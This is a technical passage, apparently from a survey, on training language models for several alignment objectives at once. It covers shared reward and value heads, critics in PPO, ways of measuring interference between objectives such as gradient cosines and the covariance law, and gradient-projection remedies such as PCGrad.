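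MO-ODPO reached better trade-offs on dialogue and summarization than soups of models trained with reinforcement learning and two other methods that put preferences or target scores in the prompt. When Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the responses, MO-ODPO's win rate was 3% to 15% higher than the baselines'.

The method is sensitive to how often training uses each set of objective weights. In dialogue, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. In summarization, drawing mostly even weights produced nearly the same behavior whatever the user requested. The best setting therefore differed between tasks. *Which Preferences to Train On?* replaces this manual tuning with MAESTRO, which keeps shifting training toward the weights that the current model handles worst.

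Liang and colleagues did not compare PRISM with MO-ODPO, but Karouzos and Aletras tested their own version of PRISM against a model that reads its weights from the prompt, training both with reinforcement learning. On Qwen3.5-9B, the prompted model had a higher hypervolume for helpfulness and harmlessness than PRISM and responded more to changes in the weights. Users could still move its scores by only 0.30 and 0.38, far less than with LambdaMix. This version of PRISM used a smaller adapter than the original and trained for 500 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, so its prefixes may have had too little training to become different from one another.

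## Reward and value heads that share the network

The heads, adapters and prefixes described so far all change which tokens a model chooses, but a network can also have heads that score text. A reward head rates a finished response, and a value head estimates from a partial response how much reward the finished version will receive. Both need much the same information about the text as a token head does, so attaching them to the same backbone saves memory and computation. Experiments have found both benefits and harms from sharing the backbone.

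### Heads that output numbers

A linear reward head has one column of $d$ weights, where a token head has one column for every token in the vocabulary:

$$r(x,y) = w_r^\top h_T + b$$

Here $h_T$ is the hidden state at the last token of the response and $b$ is a constant. For Qwen2.5-7B, $w_r$ has 3,584 weights, compared with 545 million for a token head. The usual loss is the Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs. If the data instead contain ratings on $k$ objectives, the head can have $k$ columns and learn to predict all the ratings with a squared-error loss.

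A value head has the same form but produces an estimate at every token:

$$V(s_t) = w_v^\top h_t + b, \qquad \ell_t = \tfrac12\big(V(s_t) - R\big)^2$$

The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the first $t$ tokens, and $R$ is the reward for the complete response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that some designs replace the linear layer with a small nonlinear network.

One use of value estimates is in reinforcement learning. In PPO, the language model is the actor, and the model that estimates value is the critic. Their difference in roles appears in the advantage, which measures how much better things went after a token than the critic expected. Generalized advantage estimation builds it from changes in value:

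$$\delta_t = R_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

$R_t$ is zero until the last token, where it equals $R$, and the value after the last token is zero. Suppose a three-token response receives a reward of 1, and the critic's estimates before each token are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. With $\lambda = 1$, the advantages are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, so training reinforces every token. With $\lambda = 0$, they are −0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, so training discourages the first token, because the critic's estimate fell from 0.4 to 0.3 after it. GRPO has no critic and gives all three tokens the same advantage.

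### One output per objective

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced ArmoRM, an early reward model with many outputs, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They wanted to use ratings directly because converting them to preference pairs discards information. Two responses rated 1 and 5 produce the same label as two rated 2 and 3.

"Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts" starts from an existing reward model, a Llama 3 8B network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. It freezes this network and fits 19 outputs, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, to ratings from eight datasets. Because the backbone is frozen, the fitting is plain linear regression, which was run on a CPU. Each output has its own solution, so the 19 objectives cannot interfere with one another. But each output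 can use only what is linearly readable in the hidden state, as with a token head on a frozen backbone.

A second small network, the gate, combines the 19 scores into one. It takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt and produces 19 weights that sum to 1, so safety can count for more on a dangerous request than on a mathematics problem. Wang and colleagues trained the gate on preference pairs and kept everything else frozen. Most of the scores tended to rise with verbosity, so they first subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one. They chose the multiples to remove the rank correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback.

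For any one prompt, the gate's weights are fixed, so the 19 columns reduce to a single column, just as mixed token heads reduce to one merged head. Because that column changes from prompt to prompt, *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a library for analyzing reward models, warns against treating any single direction in the hidden state as what ArmoRM rewards.

On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the reward model that supplied its backbone. The reasoning score rose from 86.4 to 97.3 and the difficult chat score from 65.1 to 76.8, while the ordinary chat score fell from 99.4 to 96.9. Wang and colleagues compared only the complete system with other reward models, so the gain could come from the ratings, the gate or the preference data that trained the gate.

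### What a sum leaves out

A reward model can score several objectives separately and still give the language model a single training signal. In *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model with four outputs, for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. It is a small RoBERTa network, so the four outputs share layers with each other but not with the language model. The researchers added the scores with equal weights into a single reward and used GRPO, with four responses per prompt, to train Qwen2.5 models on prompts designed to elicit unsafe answers.

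All four scores improved. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, safety rose from 0.42 to 0.70 and actionability from 0.53 to 0.66. The same reward model guided the training and scored the results, and the base model was the only baseline, so the experiment does not show whether adding the scores had any downside.

Because the formula adds the scores together, the total can hide differences between objectives. Suppose one response to a dangerous request scores 0.9 on actionability and 0.1 on safety, while a refusal scores 0.1 on actionability and 0.9 on safety. If their other two scores match, both responses have the same total, and GRPO gives them the same advantage. Even with equal weights, an objective has more influence when its scores vary more within a group. If safety scores differ by 0.6 and politeness scores by 0.05, safety almost entirely determines which responses training reinforces.

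Separate reward scores help only if the training method normalizes them individually, as GDPO does, adjusts conflicting gradients, or gives each objective its own parameters, as PRISM and MAH-DPO do. The policy gradient is linear in the rewards, so if the policy has one set of parameters and the reward weights are fixed, adding four separate gradients gives the same update as adding the four scores first, provided the normalization is the same. Shen and colleagues criticize single-number rewards for discarding information about trade-offs, but a better reward model alone would not solve that problem.

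As in MODPO, the weighted sum fixes the balance between objectives during training. Li, Li and colleagues planned to increase the weight on safety and train further if the finished model failed a final check on sensitive prompts, but the model passed.

### A language head that protects a reward head

Developers usually discard the token head when they turn a language model into a reward model. The new reward head starts with random weights, and its early gradients can damage useful features in the backbone. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, kept the token head and trained both heads on the same hidden states:

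$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

The preferred version of the text loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\log\pi(y^w \mid x))$, which is lower when the token head gives the preferred response a higher probability. Its default weight $\alpha$ is only 0.01, but the loss adds up over the whole response. If a response has a log-probability of −300 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the text loss is 30 and contributes 0.3 to the total. The reward loss starts at about 0.69, so the text term is a significant part of the total.

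The table gives the percentage of preferences that each reward model predicted correctly. The first test comes from the same source as the training data, and the other two come from different sources.

| Training pairs | Reward model | Same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8,000 | Frozen backbone | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Reward head only | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
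| 8,000 | Reward and token heads | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Reward head only | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Reward and token heads | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Reward head only | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Reward and token heads | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 pairs, training the backbone through the reward head alone gave lower accuracy on HHH-Alignment than freezing the backbone, which fits the idea that such training damages the backbone's features. Adding the token head raised accuracy above the frozen backbone's. With 400,000 pairs, adding the token head still improved accuracy on that test by 6.4 points.

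A larger version based on Llama 3 8B scored 87.0 on RewardBench, and an existing reward model with the same base and data scored 84.7. The advantage is less consistent against other remedies. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 400,000 pairs, the default design scored 70.8 on RewardBench and an ensemble of three ordinary reward models scored 71.0.

Yang and colleagues also selected the best of up to 405 responses by reward score and had a separate, stronger reward model rate the selections. For 7-billion-parameter reward models, the rating rose by about 1.5 with the token head and 0.5 without it. Without the token head, the reward model's own scores kept rising after the stronger model's ratings had stopped improving.

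These tests measure the reward head, and the token head is there only to help it. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested both heads in *Efficient RLHF*. They trained one network with a token head and a reward head, with a weight of 0.1 on the reward loss, and compared it with two separate networks. With Llama 7B, the shared network predicted preferences better on two datasets (95.4% against 93.5%, and 85.5% against 76.8%) and about equally well on two others. GPT-4 rated its writing as highly as that of the separate language model. With the smaller OPT 1.3B, the win rate for writing fell from 49.1% with separate networks to 43.5% with the shared one. Santacroce and colleagues suspect that the smaller network lacked the capacity for both tasks.

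### Policy and value in the same layers

Sharing a network between an actor and a critic is riskier. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) studied this in video games. PPO learned better when the actor and critic shared a network than when they used separate ones, so the critic's training produced features that the actor could use. The paper's own method did better still. It trained the two separately most of the time and periodically transferred what the critic had learned into the actor's network.

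A single network worked almost as well if the value gradient stopped at the last shared layer during policy training. This is called detaching the hidden state. The value head still takes the hidden state as input, but its gradient doesn't update the shared layers.

For a language model, the gradient on the hidden state shows how the two objectives meet. If the next token is $v$, with advantage $A_t$, and the value loss has weight $c$, then a basic policy-gradient step gives

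$$\nabla_{h_t}\mathcal{L} = -A_t\,W(e_v - p) + c\,\big(V(s_t) - R\big)\,w_v$$

The first term depends on the token, while the second always points along $w_v$ or directly opposite to it, so the two can conflict. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the actor needs features for choosing actions, that the critic needs features for predicting rewards, and that whichever loss dominates shapes the shared layers.

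Santacroce and colleagues tested this directly with PPO. All the models used LoRA adapters. One version had separate networks, Hydra-PPO had one frozen backbone with an adapter for the actor and another for the critic, and the joined version had one adapter for both. The table shows average win rates against the other methods, with GPT-4 as the judge, along with costs for Llama 7B:

| Version | Llama 7B win rate | OPT 1.3B win rate | Model memory | Time per sample |
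|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate networks | 50.7% | 56.6% | 53.2 GB | 18.8 s |
| One backbone, two adapters | 55.5% | 52.3% | 15.9 GB | 6.5 s |
| One backbone, one adapter | 46.5% | 47.5% | 14.3 GB | 5.0 s |

Joining the adapters lowered the win rate by 9 points with Llama and almost 5 with OPT. This left the Llama model slightly below its 48.5% win rate from before PPO. Nearly all the memory savings came from sharing the frozen backbone, since a second adapter added only 1.6 GB. With two adapters, the shared backbone did better than separate networks on Llama but about 4 points worse on OPT, where it was already behind before PPO.

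The harm varied by dataset. With Llama, the joined version trailed by 18 points on summarization and by 15 on StackExchange questions, where it often learned to repeat itself. It trailed by 4 on general instructions and led by 1 on a set of assistant dialogues.

Opposing gradients may not be the only cause. The joined version had half as many adapter parameters and had to train both objectives at one learning rate. With two adapters, Santacroce and colleagues set the actor's rate 10 to 100 times higher than the critic's on most datasets. They also needed several attempts to find stable settings for the joined version.

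In their first experiment, by contrast, a token head and a reward head trained the same layers of the Llama model with little trouble. The targets were fixed and largely compatible, since the response that the token head learned to produce was also the one that the reward head learned to score higher. During PPO, the critic has to predict the rewards of a policy that keeps changing, and the policy learns from the critic's predictions even when they are wrong.

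### Where practice stands in 2026

Many language-model developers have avoided the problem by dropping the critic. *Le Critique* (2026) describes a shift from PPO to critic-free methods such as GRPO. PPO's critic was typically a copy of the language model with a scalar head. A full-size critic roughly doubles the memory and compute needed for optimization, and a poorly trained one can make results worse.

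Researchers are again using critics for long reasoning and agent tasks, usually with separate parameters from the actor. One reason for separating them is that the critic often needs much larger updates than the actor, the reverse of Santacroce and colleagues' settings. *Turn-PPO* (2025) recommends a critic learning rate 5 to 10 times the actor's. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, uses a separate full-size critic at 15 times the actor's rate. It measures the critic's explained variance, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. In its tests with a 27-billion-parameter model, raising the learning-rate ratio from 10 to 20 changed this score from −39 to 0.11.

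*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) identifies another difficulty, which is that a value head's weights can receive a much larger gradient than the hidden state does. For a linear head, the gradient on the weights is $(V - R)\,h$, and the gradient on the hidden state is $(V - R)\,w_v$. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers around 1 in size and the head is initialized at the paper's recommended scale, about 1/4,097 per weight, an error of 1 gives the first gradient a length of 64 and the second a length of about 0.016. If the training program limits the total gradient to length 1, a common setting, it shrinks both by a factor of 64, and the backbone barely learns.

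They raise the limit to 10 for the critic. In a shared network, the same clipping would also shrink the policy's gradient.

With these changes, a critic can improve results enough to justify training it. On a 397-billion-parameter model, S3AC averaged 87.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 85.1% for a modern variant of GRPO. On a 35-billion-parameter model, S3AC averaged 80.5% on seven benchmarks and the GRPO variant averaged 76.4%, although S3AC also used its critic to select training prompts in that comparison. When each prompt received only one response, S3AC reached 80.9%, while the best critic-free method peaked at 70.4% before declining.

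Sharing remains common where a second network would take too much time or memory, especially in robotics. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) trained a robot-control model with PPO and found that a separate critic earned similar rewards to a shared one but took 35% longer to train and used 83% more memory. Other robotics results support detaching. In *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025), a shared network did worse than separate ones unless the critic's updates did not change it. *ADAPT* (2026), a navigation system, detaches the hidden state for the same reason. Full sharing also persists in language models. The PPO baseline in *CLaaS* (2026), for example, attaches a value head to the actor's Qwen3-8B backbone and trains both at the same rate.

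Adding heads does not always improve a critic, even when they serve the same objective. The critic in *TPPO* (2026) estimates an initial value and then a series of changes to it. Training was less stable when the initial value had its own head than when one head estimated both. With separate heads, the split between the initial value and the later changes also varied from run to run, probably because many splits give the same final estimate.

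A detached value head can work only if the language model's hidden states already contain the information it needs. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) found that they do in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*. Their method, POISE, replaces the critic with a linear regression on the policy's hidden states and its uncertainty about the tokens it generated. The regression predicts the average reward for a prompt, and its gradient never reaches the policy. To avoid biasing the updates, POISE generates two responses per prompt and uses each one's features to set the other's baseline.

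In tests on models from 1.5 to 120 billion parameters, this small regression was often at least as accurate as a separately trained critic the size of the policy. However, the regression had more input, because it used a response as well as the prompt, while the critic used only the prompt. POISE gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it cannot replace the token-by-token estimates that S3AC gets from a full critic.

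## How interference between objectives is measured and how often it occurs

Training on several objectives at once can lower a model's score on one of them. Researchers look for this interference in the finished model's scores, in the gradients during training, and in the rewards for responses the model generates during training. These measures can give different results. In the largest study so far, joint training reduced one model's accuracy by a third, although the objectives' gradients rarely opposed each other.

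### The gap between separate and joint training

The most direct measure compares a model trained on objective $i$ alone with a model trained on all the objectives:

$$G_i = S_i^{\text{alone}} - S_i^{\text{joint}}$$

A positive gap means that joint training reduced performance on the objective. Measuring the gap requires training a separate model for each objective, and the separate and jointly trained models must see the same number of examples for that objective. The gap does not show when the drop occurred or which parameters caused it, and any flaw in the scoring affects the result.

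*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, by Yining Lu and Meng Jiang of the University of Notre Dame, uses a definition that needs only the joint run. Interference occurs when one objective's score falls from its peak by more than ordinary noise and by more than 15% of its range, while another objective improves after that peak. This definition misses cases where an objective levels off at a lower score than it would have reached if trained alone.

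### The cosine between gradients

For two objectives with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ on the shared parameters, the cosine is

$$\cos(g_1, g_2) = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}$$

A small gradient step for objective 2 changes the loss of objective 1 by $-\eta\, g_1 \cdot g_2$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of the two losses. If the cosine between the gradients is negative, a step that improves one objective worsens the other. In a model with several heads, the comparison uses the gradients of the backbone.

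Each measured gradient includes noise from the batch of examples used to compute it. With billions of parameters, the noise vectors from two batches are nearly orthogonal, which pulls the measured cosine toward zero. Suppose each objective's true gradient has length 1, the noise has length 3 and the true cosine is −0.5. The measured gradients then have length $\sqrt{10}$ and a cosine of about −0.05, so the objectives appear to barely conflict.

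Comparing two batches of the same objective shows how strong this effect is. Their true cosine is 1, but in this example the measured one is 0.1. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the same-objective cosines, then

$$\cos_{\text{true}} \approx \frac{\cos_{\text{measured}}}{\sqrt{b_1 b_2}}$$

which gives $-0.05/0.1 = -0.5$.

*Decoupling Endpoint and Semantic Transition Learning for Zero-Shot Composed Image Retrieval* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related correction for an image-search model. It subtracts the cross-objective cosine from the same-objective cosine in each layer. In the example, the difference is 0.15, but larger batches that cut the noise to length 1 would raise it to 0.75, while the true conflict would not change and the ratio would stay at −0.5. In the image-search model, conflict was greatest in the middle and deep layers of the text encoder. If language models follow the same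 pattern, much of the conflict in MAH-DPO would occur before the heads separate the objectives.

Estimating a cosine reliably can take a lot of data. *GradAlign* (2026), which selects training problems for reinforcement learning by gradient cosine, compared two independent sets of estimates. Their correlation was 0.30 with 32 generated responses per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512.

The expected cosine between task gradients also depends on the training method. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) assumes that the gradients of all responses share a common component. Supervised fine-tuning adds these gradients together, so the common component remains and keeps the cosine positive. Reinforcement learning weights them by advantages that sum to zero, so the common component cancels. DPO should also cancel it, because it subtracts the rejected response's gradient from the preferred response's.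 A cosine near zero is therefore less surprising in DPO than in supervised fine-tuning.

The cosine also ignores the lengths of the gradients. Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, used DPO to train Janus-Pro, which answers questions about images and generates images. The two tasks share a backbone but have separate text and image outputs, much like a model with two heads. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the average cosine between the two tasks' gradients was −0.0001, while the same-task cosines were 0.040 for answering questions and 0.006 for generating images. After correction for noise, the cosine between the tasks was still within 0.01 of zero.

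Training on questions alone raised the question score by 0.26 on a six-point scale, but training on both tasks lowered it by 0.01. Rao and Rachuri attribute this to the image gradient, which was about 14 times as long as the text gradient because each image has 576 tokens and a text answer has about 30 to 100. But when they reweighted the losses to balance the gradients, the improvement was at most 0.04, so the difference in gradient length is probably not the full explanation.

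### The covariance law

The third measure is the covariance between one objective's reward and the combined score. It is positive when responses with a high combined score also tend to have a high reward for that objective. Lu and Jiang prove that its sign determines whether a small update helps or harms the objective.

Take a single prompt. The model gives response $y$ the probability $p(y)$. The response has a reward $r_m(y)$ for objective $m$ and a combined score $s(y)$, such as a weighted sum of all the rewards. Suppose one update moves the model to the distribution with the highest average score, minus a penalty of $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence from the current model. This is the same kind of problem that DPO starts from, so the solution has the same form:

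$$p^+(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{\eta s(y)}}{\sum_u p(u)\,e^{\eta s(u)}}$$

When $\eta$ is small, $e^{\eta s}$ is approximately $1 + \eta s$, and the denominator is approximately $1 + \eta \bar{s}$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average score. Dividing gives

$$p^+(y) \approx p(y)\,\big[1 + \eta\,(s(y) - \bar{s})\big]$$

Responses that score above average become more likely, and the others become less likely. Multiplying both sides by $r_m(y)$ and adding up over all responses gives the change in the average reward:

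$$\mathbb{E}_{p^+}[r_m] - \mathbb{E}_p[r_m] \approx \eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_p[r_m s] - \mathbb{E}_p[r_m]\,\bar{s}\big) = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_p(r_m, s)$$

Averaging over prompts gives the covariance law. If $s$ is a weighted sum with training weights $\alpha_j$, the covariance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s) = \alpha_m \mathrm{Var}(r_m) + \sum_{j \neq m} \alpha_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

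The first part is never negative, so an objective declines only if the other rewards favor different responses strongly enough to outweigh it.

Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with a model that has just two possible answers to a prompt. To put numbers on their example, suppose answer A is correct but long and badly laid out, so it earns 1 for accuracy and 0 for clarity and conciseness. Answer B is wrong but clear and short, so it earns 0, 1 and 1. With equal weights, A scores 1/3 and B scores 2/3. If the model currently chooses A 80% of the time, the covariance between accuracy and the combined score is

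$$0.8 \times 0.2 \times (1 - 0) \times \left(\tfrac13 - \tfrac23\right) = -0.053$$

With $\eta = 1$, the law predicts that accuracy will fall from 0.800 to 0.747. The exact update multiplies the odds of B by $e^{1/3}$, or 1.40, which brings accuracy to 0.741. After ten updates, accuracy is 0.125, while the average combined score has risen from 0.400 to 0.625. If accuracy had a weight of 0.6 and the other objectives 0.2 each, A would score higher than B and accuracy would rise. COVER, Lu and Jiang's proposed training method, makes this kind of adjustment during training.

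### Why the law describes only one update

The covariance depends on the responses the model currently generates, and every update changes them. In the example, repeating the first predicted change ten times would give an accuracy of 0.267, more than twice the true value.

The sign of the covariance can also change during training. Suppose there is a third answer, C, which is wrong, long and unclear and scores 0, and the model starts with probabilities of 9% for A, 1% for B and 90% for C. The covariance is positive at first because A scores far above the average, and accuracy climbs to 32% by the seventh update. By then B is common enough to push the average score above A's, so A starts to lose probability, and accuracy falls to 8% by the fourteenth update.

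The law also leaves out shared parameters. It assumes training can adjust each prompt's probabilities independently, but in a real network, an update for one prompt also changes the answers to others. This makes the law a poor test of interference in models with several heads. Each MAH-DPO head trains only on its own objective, so that objective's reward is also the score, and a reward's covariance with itself cannot be negative. The law would predict no interference even if the heads' updates conflicted strongly in the shared backbone.

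### How often interference occurred

Lu and Jiang compared nine existing scalarization methods. Five combine the rewards, for example with fixed equal weights, and four combine the gradients. They tested nine models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and six datasets for mathematics, instruction following, programming, safety and summarization, though not every combination of these. All training used reinforcement learning.

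The main comparison applied the nine methods and COVER to three small models, using MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The accuracy reward checks the final answer. The clarity reward requires a marked answer and visible steps, such as numbered items. A response earns the conciseness reward if it is shorter than the average response generated so far in training.

Of the 30 runs, 19 showed interference by the fall-from-peak definition, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. Eighteen of the 19 were on the two Qwen2.5 models, one base and one instruction-tuned. On Qwen3-1.7B, only fixed equal weights caused interference. Excluding PAMA, a method that barely changed any of the models, 18 of 27 runs showed interference. Lu and Jiang repeated the comparison with GRPO and found interference in 20 or 21 of 30 runs (they give both figures), with the same pattern across models.

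They also trained the Qwen2.5 base model on each objective alone. This provides the score gaps, averaged over three runs:

| Trained on | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Tokens per response |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing (starting model) | 0.020 | 0.030 | 1.000 | 989 |
| Accuracy | 0.535 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 505 |
| Clarity | 0.134 | 0.948 | 0.007 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2 |
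| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 113 |

Accuracy ended 0.176 lower and conciseness 0.031 lower in joint training than when each was trained alone, while clarity ended 0.044 higher. The accuracy gap is much larger than the variation between runs. Accuracy peaked at 0.594 and then fell by 0.059 when trained alone, but peaked at 0.500 and then fell by 0.141 in joint training. Just over half of the gap therefore comes from the lower peak, which the fall-from-peak definition does not count.

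The conciseness reward probably explains much of this loss. Its standard becomes stricter as responses get shorter, so it keeps rewarding further cuts, and the jointly trained model's responses ended up less than a quarter as long, in tokens, as those of the model trained on accuracy. Scores also fell as outputs got shorter on other datasets. In programming, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. In summarization, coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. The instruction-following test defined helpfulness by word count, so helpfulness and conciseness directly conflicted.

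Much of the study concerns one conflict, between completing a task and keeping the answer short. Helpfulness and honesty may interfere with each other less, or in other ways. The study found no interference on two datasets, one of grade-school mathematics and one on safety, although the safety score was already 0.999 before training.

The problem also occurred in larger models. Lu and Jiang ran one method at a time on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B. They suggest that training stalls more easily when a model gives the best response a low probability, but the quantities in this theory take too much computation to calculate for real models.

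All of these runs used language models with a single output head. Interference was common in some of the models, but the runs did not test whether separate heads would reduce it.

### Interference that the other measures missed

Lu and Jiang also tracked the cosines between the objectives' gradients. In all three models, the cosines were mostly zero or positive and drifted toward zero during training, so the objectives did not conflict by the usual standard. These cosines have no same-objective baseline, so noise may account for some of the drift. Still, the result means a developer cannot rule out interference just because the measured gradient conflict is low.

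The covariance was an inconsistent indicator of decline. On the instruction-following test, the covariance for helpfulness was negative on 42% of prompts, and helpfulness declined. But accuracy on MATH-500 fell well below its peak even though its covariance was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts, and coverage in summarization collapsed with negative covariance on only 2% of prompts.

Lu and Jiang explain these failures by noting that the law covers only one update. That explanation is incomplete, because if every update raised accuracy, the whole run should too. The covariance may have been negative later in training even though its average was positive. This is less likely for the programming score, which fell from the first evaluation onward despite a positive average covariance. Alternatively, updates for some prompts may have damaged the answers to others through the shared parameters,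 an effect the law does not account for.

### What preference data can predict

Two objectives can be strongly correlated and still conflict on many individual samples. Shen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.715 between helpfulness and honesty, yet the two disagreed on 24.2% of samples. This is close to the rate expected if the scores follow a joint normal distribution. Under that assumption, two scores with correlation $\rho$ rank two random responses in opposite orders with probability $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$, which is 24.6% for $\rho = 0.715$.

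Truthfulness correlates at 0.744 with honesty but only 0.490 with helpfulness. By the same formula, helpfulness and truthfulness would disagree on about a third of samples, so that pair may be a harder test than helpfulness and honesty.

*Which Objectives Need a Dial?* tests whether such figures predict the outcome of training. It pairs helpfulness with other objectives from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated, and from HelpSteer, which people rated. The correlation comes from scores of the starting model's responses, and the conflict rate comes from the preference data. For each pair of objectives, the researchers trained MODPO models with different weights and checked whether both objectives improved:

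| Objective paired with helpfulness | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| HelpSteer: correctness | 0.981 | 2.7% | All |
| HelpSteer: coherence | 0.911 | 6.7% | All |
| HelpSteer: complexity | 0.095 | 20.2% | Two of five |
| HelpSteer: longer answers | −0.162 | 22.6% | One |
| HelpSteer: shorter answers | 0.162 | 77.4% | None |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 0.854 | 18.1% | None |
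| UltraFeedback: instruction following | 0.879 | 16.4% | None |
| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 0.810 | 19.2% | None |

The figures predicted the HelpSteer results fairly well but failed on UltraFeedback, where every model scored lower on the second objective than the starting model. Much of this apparent interference may have come from how the models generated text. The UltraFeedback models wrote up to 970 words and repeated themselves heavily. Regenerating the answers with limits on repetition raised both UltraFeedback scores by 0.10 to 0.15 but hardly changed the HelpSteer scores. A score gap can therefore reflect long, repetitive answers as well as a conflict between objectives. Each result comes from one training run, and these models also had a single output head.

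### How to measure interference between heads

To test whether separate heads reduce interference, researchers could train four models from the same starting point. One would train only on helpfulness and another only on honesty. The other two would train on both objectives, one with a single head and one with a head per objective. All models trained on an objective would use the same pairs for it in the same order, and the two joint models would give the objectives the same weights. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show how much the scores vary by chance.

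Researchers should label the same pairs of responses for both objectives. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) argues that gradient conflicts reveal how tasks are related only if the tasks' training examples overlap by more than about 30%. Otherwise, the gradients may differ because the data differ. It is unclear how much Shen and colleagues' helpfulness and honesty pairs overlap, but researchers could build a shared set from UltraFeedback's ratings.

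With shared pairs, the starting cosine of the single-head model is easy to estimate. A pair on which the labels agree gives both objectives the same gradient, and a pair on which they disagree gives them exactly opposite gradients. If 24.2% of pairs disagree, and the gradients of different pairs are equally long and otherwise unrelated, the cosine on a common batch is

$$0.758 - 0.242 = 0.516$$

This apparent cooperation hides complete conflict in almost a quarter of the pairs. Researchers should therefore record agreeing and disagreeing pairs separately. On the disagreeing pairs alone, the single-head model starts with a cosine of −1. The earlier estimate for short MAH-DPO runs suggests that separate heads would leave the cosine below −0.9. If the cosine rose much closer to zero, the heads would be reducing conflict in the backbone, as Shen and colleagues claim.

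The program would also need to compute each objective's backbone gradient on two separate batches at regular intervals, without updating the model. Researchers could use these four gradients to correct for noise, calculate the relative lengths, and compare the objectives layer by layer. Computing the gradients every 50 steps in a 1,400-step run would add 112 batches, or about 8% more computation.

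The score gaps would show whether any change in the gradients matters. If the multi-head model had smaller gaps than the single-head model but similar backbone cosines, its advantage would probably come from the output layers. If its gaps were no smaller, the extra heads would not be reducing interference, regardless of the cosines.

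## Reducing interference in the shared parameters

With separate heads, conflicting labels update different output matrices, but the shared backbone still receives a weighted sum of all the objectives' gradients. Researchers have tried to reduce conflict there by changing how training combines the gradients, how much weight each objective gets, and which directions each objective's updates can take.

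### Removing the conflicting part of a gradient

The best-known way to change the combined gradient is PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced it in 2020 for networks that learn several tasks. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, give the version for two objectives. If the gradients have a negative dot product, PCGrad removes from each one the part that points against the other, and then adds the results:

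$$\tilde g_1 = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2, \qquad \tilde g_2 = g_2 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|^2}\,g_1$$

If the dot product is zero or positive, PCGrad uses the ordinary sum.

In the earlier example, the step for the helpfulness loss was $(4, 0)$ and the step for the honesty loss was $(-1, 1)$. Their average, $(1.5, 0.5)$, increases the honesty loss. Because the dot product of the two steps is negative ($-4$), PCGrad changes both. The helpfulness step becomes $(2, 2)$, which is perpendicular to the original honesty step, and the honesty step becomes $(0, 1)$, which is perpendicular to the original helpfulness step. The new average is $(1, 1.5)$, and a small step in that direction reduces both losses.

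This protection holds for any two conflicting gradients because neither projected gradient opposes the other objective. But with three or more objectives, removing one conflict can create another.

The optimizer can also undo the correction. Adam rescales each parameter's gradient, so its first step depends only on the signs. The gradients $(1.5, 0.5)$ and $(1, 1.5)$ would then produce the same step, which changes both parameters equally. Fang and colleagues note that the guarantees for their method likewise apply to the direction before the optimizer rescales it.

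### The shortest combination of gradients

The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which dates from 2009, chooses weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

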